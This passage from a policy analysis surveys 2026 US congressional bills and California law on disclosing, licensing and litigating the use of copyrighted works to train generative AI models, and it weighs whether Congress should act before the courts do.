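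The *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks Act*, a bill in Congress, would add an administrative subpoena to copyright law that owners could use to get a developer's training records. An owner would have to swear that she believed in good faith that the developer had trained on her work and that she wanted the records to protect her rights. If the developer ignored the subpoena, a court would presume that it had copied the work unless it proved otherwise. The developer could still argue that the copying was fair use, so the bill would help an owner start a lawsuit without making her more likely to win on fair use, the main question.

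IP Update's *TRAIN Act targets transparency in generative AI training practices* (2026) describes the bill's aim as helping creators identify the use of their work in training and then pursue compensation. Their access to training records depends largely on what a court would accept as a good-faith belief that their work was used. A novelist whose book is in Library Genesis has decent grounds for that belief. A photographer who has never seen a chatbot reproduce her pictures needs the records most but may have only a suspicion.

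Schiff introduced his other bill, the CLEAR Act, with John Curtis, a Utah Republican, on 10 February 2026. Under the U.S. Congress' *S. 3813* (2026), developers would have to notify the Register of Copyrights about the copyrighted works they used to build generative models. An owner could sue over a missing notice, according to IPWatchdog's *CLEAR Act Would Establish Notice Requirements for Copyrighted Works* (2026). The developer could have to pay the Copyright Office $5,000 for each failure, up to $2.5 million. The owner would recover legal costs and keep any ordinary copyright claim.

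A developer would reach that cap after 500 failures, so leaving a million works off its notice would cost it $2.50 per work. The other remedy is stronger, because a judge could forbid the developer to use the undisclosed material in its models until it corrected the notice. The developer might then have to withdraw a finished model, since it is hard to remove one book from the weights.

Developers object that identifying tens of millions of works would be costly and complicated, and they fear the lawsuits that would follow, according to the payments news site PYMNTS. The first objection has some substance, because copyright attaches automatically to almost everything people write. A complete list for a large language model could run to billions of pages unless Congress limited it to registered works. The second objection is a reason for the bill, since a company confident of its fair use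 defence has less to fear from disclosing what it copied.

Unions representing actors, directors, writers and musicians endorsed the CLEAR Act, as did the record labels' trade group. The Motion Picture Association was not among the endorsers, according to the music site mxdwn. The site reports that studios have disagreed about how to respond to AI and that the industry has held that existing copyright law is adequate. A studio may want both to license its films to AI developers and to use AI itself, which would give it less reason than a novelist to want a new rule.

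Sending the notices to the Register could also become awkward. In June 2026 the House passed, by voice vote, the bill that would let the President choose the Register. It would also end the Library of Congress's supervision of the Copyright Office and give the Register several more powers, Techdirt reported. If the Senate passed both that bill and the CLEAR Act, AI developers would send their notices to a Register chosen by a President who thinks the developers have done nothing wrong.

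### Senator Blackburn's draft

On 18 March 2026, two days before the White House published its framework, Senator Marsha Blackburn released nearly 300 pages of draft legislation that she named the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. The draft contradicts President Trump's position on copyright. *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary from her office, states that copying or processing protected work without permission to train, fine-tune or develop AI would not be fair use. The summary does not distinguish between commercial uses, such as a company's chatbot, and research uses, such as a university's study of old newspapers.

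This clause answers the question before the courts more directly than anything in the other bills. It would replace the four-factor, case-by-case fair use inquiry with one rule, and it would reverse the reasoning in the Anthropic and Meta rulings for any copying it covered. Blackburn's office says the clause "makes clear" what the law is. If Congress used wording like that, rights holders would no doubt argue that training had never been fair use, and developers would answer that a new statute cannot make them liable for earlier copying.

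The draft also includes the TRAIN Act's subpoena provision, protection against digital replicas, a duty of care for AI developers and child safety rules. In April Blackburn presented the package as meeting the objectives of Trump's framework, and her office's *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026) listed conservative leaders and creators' groups who supported it. The package does meet those objectives on replicas and children, but on training it proposes the kind of law that the White House asked Congress not to pass.

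### Where the bills stand

Giella also lists the COPIED Act, S. 1396, among the bills that would make some training unlawful. The bill would require developers to get consent to train on works that carry digital information about their origin.

The proposal closest to the White House's idea of collective bargaining came from Democrats. The Protect Working Musicians Act would let independent musicians license their music together to streaming services or AI companies without breaking antitrust law (Robertson, 2026, *US House bill would create antitrust safe harbor*). It would not help newspapers or novelists. Deborah Ross of North Carolina and three other Democrats sponsored the bill (U.S. Congress, 2026, *H.R. 9253*).

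| Bill | What it would change | Main sponsors | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPIED Act | Consent to train on works marked with their origin | Cantwell (D), Blackburn (R) | Introduced April 2025 |
| AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act | Consent to train on a person's work or data | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Introduced July 2025 |
| TRAIN Act | Subpoenas for training records | Welch (D), Blackburn (R), Schiff (D), Hawley (R); in the House, Dean (D), Moran (R) | Introduced July 2025 in the Senate, January 2026 in the House |
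| CLEAR Act | Notice of works used | Schiff (D), Curtis (R) | Introduced February 2026 |
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | Unlicensed training is not fair use | Blackburn (R) | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
| Protect Working Musicians Act | Joint licensing by independent musicians | Ross (D) | Introduced June 2026 |

None of these appears to have got past a committee by early December 2026. No prominent bill would declare training lawful, either. Developers probably don't much want one, because they have won the two main rulings on generative AI so far, and a debate over an exemption would invite amendments requiring them to pay. They wanted Congress to give them relief from state regulation instead.

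### Republicans against Republicans

Hawley and Blackburn have each joined Democrats on two of these bills, and their positions on this subject are closer to those of Blumenthal and Welch than to President Trump's. Trump and Sacks base their argument on the race with China and treat every other interest as secondary. Hawley responded to that argument at his hearing by saying that when companies talk about China, they mean "let us steal everything from you".

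The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, sided with the President against Blackburn. Its *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) accused her of undermining American technological leadership "irreparably" and gave the fair use clause as its first example. Calling the damage irreparable assumes that developers could not adapt by licensing, which is doubtful for books and news, though less so for the wider web.

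Blackburn's objections to technology companies go beyond copyright. Her draft would require outside audits of AI systems for bias against conservatives. It would also, after two years, repeal section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. To her, a copyright exemption looks like another favour to companies she considers hostile to her voters and careless with children.

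The administration also makes a populist argument. In the New York case, the Justice Department warned that licence fees would mostly subsidise "old mainstream media companies". Its target is more or less the New York Times, whereas Hawley's is Meta. A Republican who dislikes both companies has no obvious side to take, and novelists and session musicians don't fit very well into either argument, because both are about powerful enemies.

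Democrats are also divided, though less openly. Schiff represents California, where most of the film industry and many of the leading AI developers are based. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, spent part of 2026 writing a bill with a California Republican that would restrain state AI laws, as the AI industry had been asking.

### California's disclosure law

Federal copyright law already prevents states from creating rights equivalent to copyright, so California could not make developers buy licences, but it can make them describe what they trained on. Since January 2026, its Training Data Transparency Act (AB 2013) has required developers to publish a summary of their datasets, including whether these contain copyrighted work. The law covers every large developer because it applies, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025), to anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative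 AI system for public use by Californians.

PYMNTS describes the first summaries as short on detail. A novelist can learn from them that a dataset includes copyrighted books, but not whether it includes hers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted in an analysis that many creators don't know which works developers have used and that the federal question of fair use was unresolved. The law is weak, but it gives copyright owners some information about training data, which no federal statute does, and it has been at risk for most of the time it has existed.

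In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The ban would have overridden California's AI laws, according to Goodwin. Blackburn negotiated a softer version with Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who led the effort in the Senate, to protect state laws on children and on the use of people's voices, but then withdrew her support. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. An attempt to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill also failed, shortly before Trump signed his December order calling for one national standard.

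From then on, supporters of preemption had to offer something in return, and copyright owners were among those with demands. In Latham & Watkins's comparison of the two March proposals, the White House wanted broad preemption with light regulation, while Blackburn combined preemption with new liability and a rewritten copyright rule. Barnes & Thornburg thinks the savings clause in Blackburn's draft could leave many state transparency laws standing, so the draft may preempt less than its slogan of "one federal rulebook" suggests. Hawley and Blumenthal would expressly preserve existing state law.

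The talks that followed gave creators something much narrower. In early June Trahan and Jay Obernolte, the California Republican, published a draft that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). California's law on disclosing training data would be an obvious candidate for suspension, since it plainly concerns development. Days later, Stan reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (2026) that the administration was offering to back two online safety measures and the NO FAKES Act, which covers digital replicas, in exchange for blocking state AI laws. None of the three measures concerns training.

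Congress kept advancing legislation on digital replicas but not on AI training. By 18 June the Senate Judiciary Committee had approved a bill that would make platforms take down unlicensed deepfakes, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Legis1's *House Committee Weighs Copyright, AI and Anti-Piracy Web Reforms* (2026) describes a House subcommittee hearing on copyright and the internet on 30 June, where members of both parties were again concerned about replicas, as well as foreign piracy websites. These subjects are easier because developers can give way on them without losing much. OpenAI needs text to make ChatGPT, but it can sell the product without imitating Taylor Swift.

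By September the Senate negotiations had turned to safety. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that senators were drafting a duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block unsafe models, and an override of state laws. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) described a separate measure under which the Federal Trade Commission would enforce disclosure by certain AI companies, though it is unclear whether this would cover training data. The talks then stalled, and at the end of the month *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not even manage to introduce a bill before the election.

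If Congress preempts state laws on AI development without passing the TRAIN Act or something like it, copyright owners will know less about training data than they do now, because they will lose California's summaries. They would gain protection against impersonation, which helps performers but does almost nothing for writers.

### Should Congress wait for the courts?

The case for waiting starts with the flexibility of fair use, which Congress declined to freeze in 1976 because technology was changing fast. AI has changed faster than photocopiers did. A statute written in 2023 would probably have covered training and overlooked retrieval, which much of the licensing money now pays for. Courts also see better evidence than Congress does. Experts in the New York cases have tested OpenAI's models and searched its chat logs, while Hawley's witnesses had five minutes each for their opening statements.

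The Copyright Office advised waiting to see whether a licensing market would grow. The White House also advised waiting, but for judges to rule, preferably in favor of its position.

However, courts are slow and their remedies are crude. Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020, and the case was still not over in November 2026. Oracle's case against Google took eleven years. A settlement like Anthropic's can also end a case before an appeals court rules. A judge can't design a payment scheme for a whole industry. Compulsory licences and a general opt-out system, which Giella lists among the next Congress's options, would need legislation.

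The White House's worry about interfering with the courts applies to only some of these bills. Courts normally presume that a new statute governs only later conduct unless Congress says otherwise. Congress could therefore require payment for copying done after 2027 and leave Stein to decide whether OpenAI's earlier copying was fair. A disclosure law would not address whether copying is fair use. The worry does apply to Blackburn's clause, because it is written as a statement of what fair use already means.

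Delay in Congress benefits AI developers more than most copyright owners. Developers continue to train models, and each year more businesses depend on them, which makes any later restriction more disruptive and therefore less likely. The developers' potential liability also grows, but a large company can bear that risk more easily than a start-up whose investors may ask what happens if it loses a lawsuit.

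Some copyright owners benefit from the uncertainty. A developer that doesn't know how the courts will rule has a reason to pay the Times or News Corp to avoid or settle a lawsuit, and it would lose that reason if it won. Owners who can neither sell a licence nor sue lose the most by waiting. They also face a deadline, because an owner generally has three years to bring a copyright claim. Many courts count the three years from when the owner discovered the copying or should have discovered it, but she would then have to argue about when she should have known of copies that the developer never disclosed. If an author's book was used to train a model in 2021, her claim may have expired by the time the law becomes clear.

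Democrats are set to control both chambers from January, and the midterms could bring a federal AI standard and tougher oversight, according to Athena Smith (2026) in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*. Democrats have sponsored or co-sponsored every bill in the table except Blackburn's, so the committees should be friendlier to those bills. Trump can still veto any bill Congress passes, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers. A law requiring consent or payment would probably need that margin. Trump could sign a disclosure law without giving up his view that training is lawful, although developers would ask him not to sign it.
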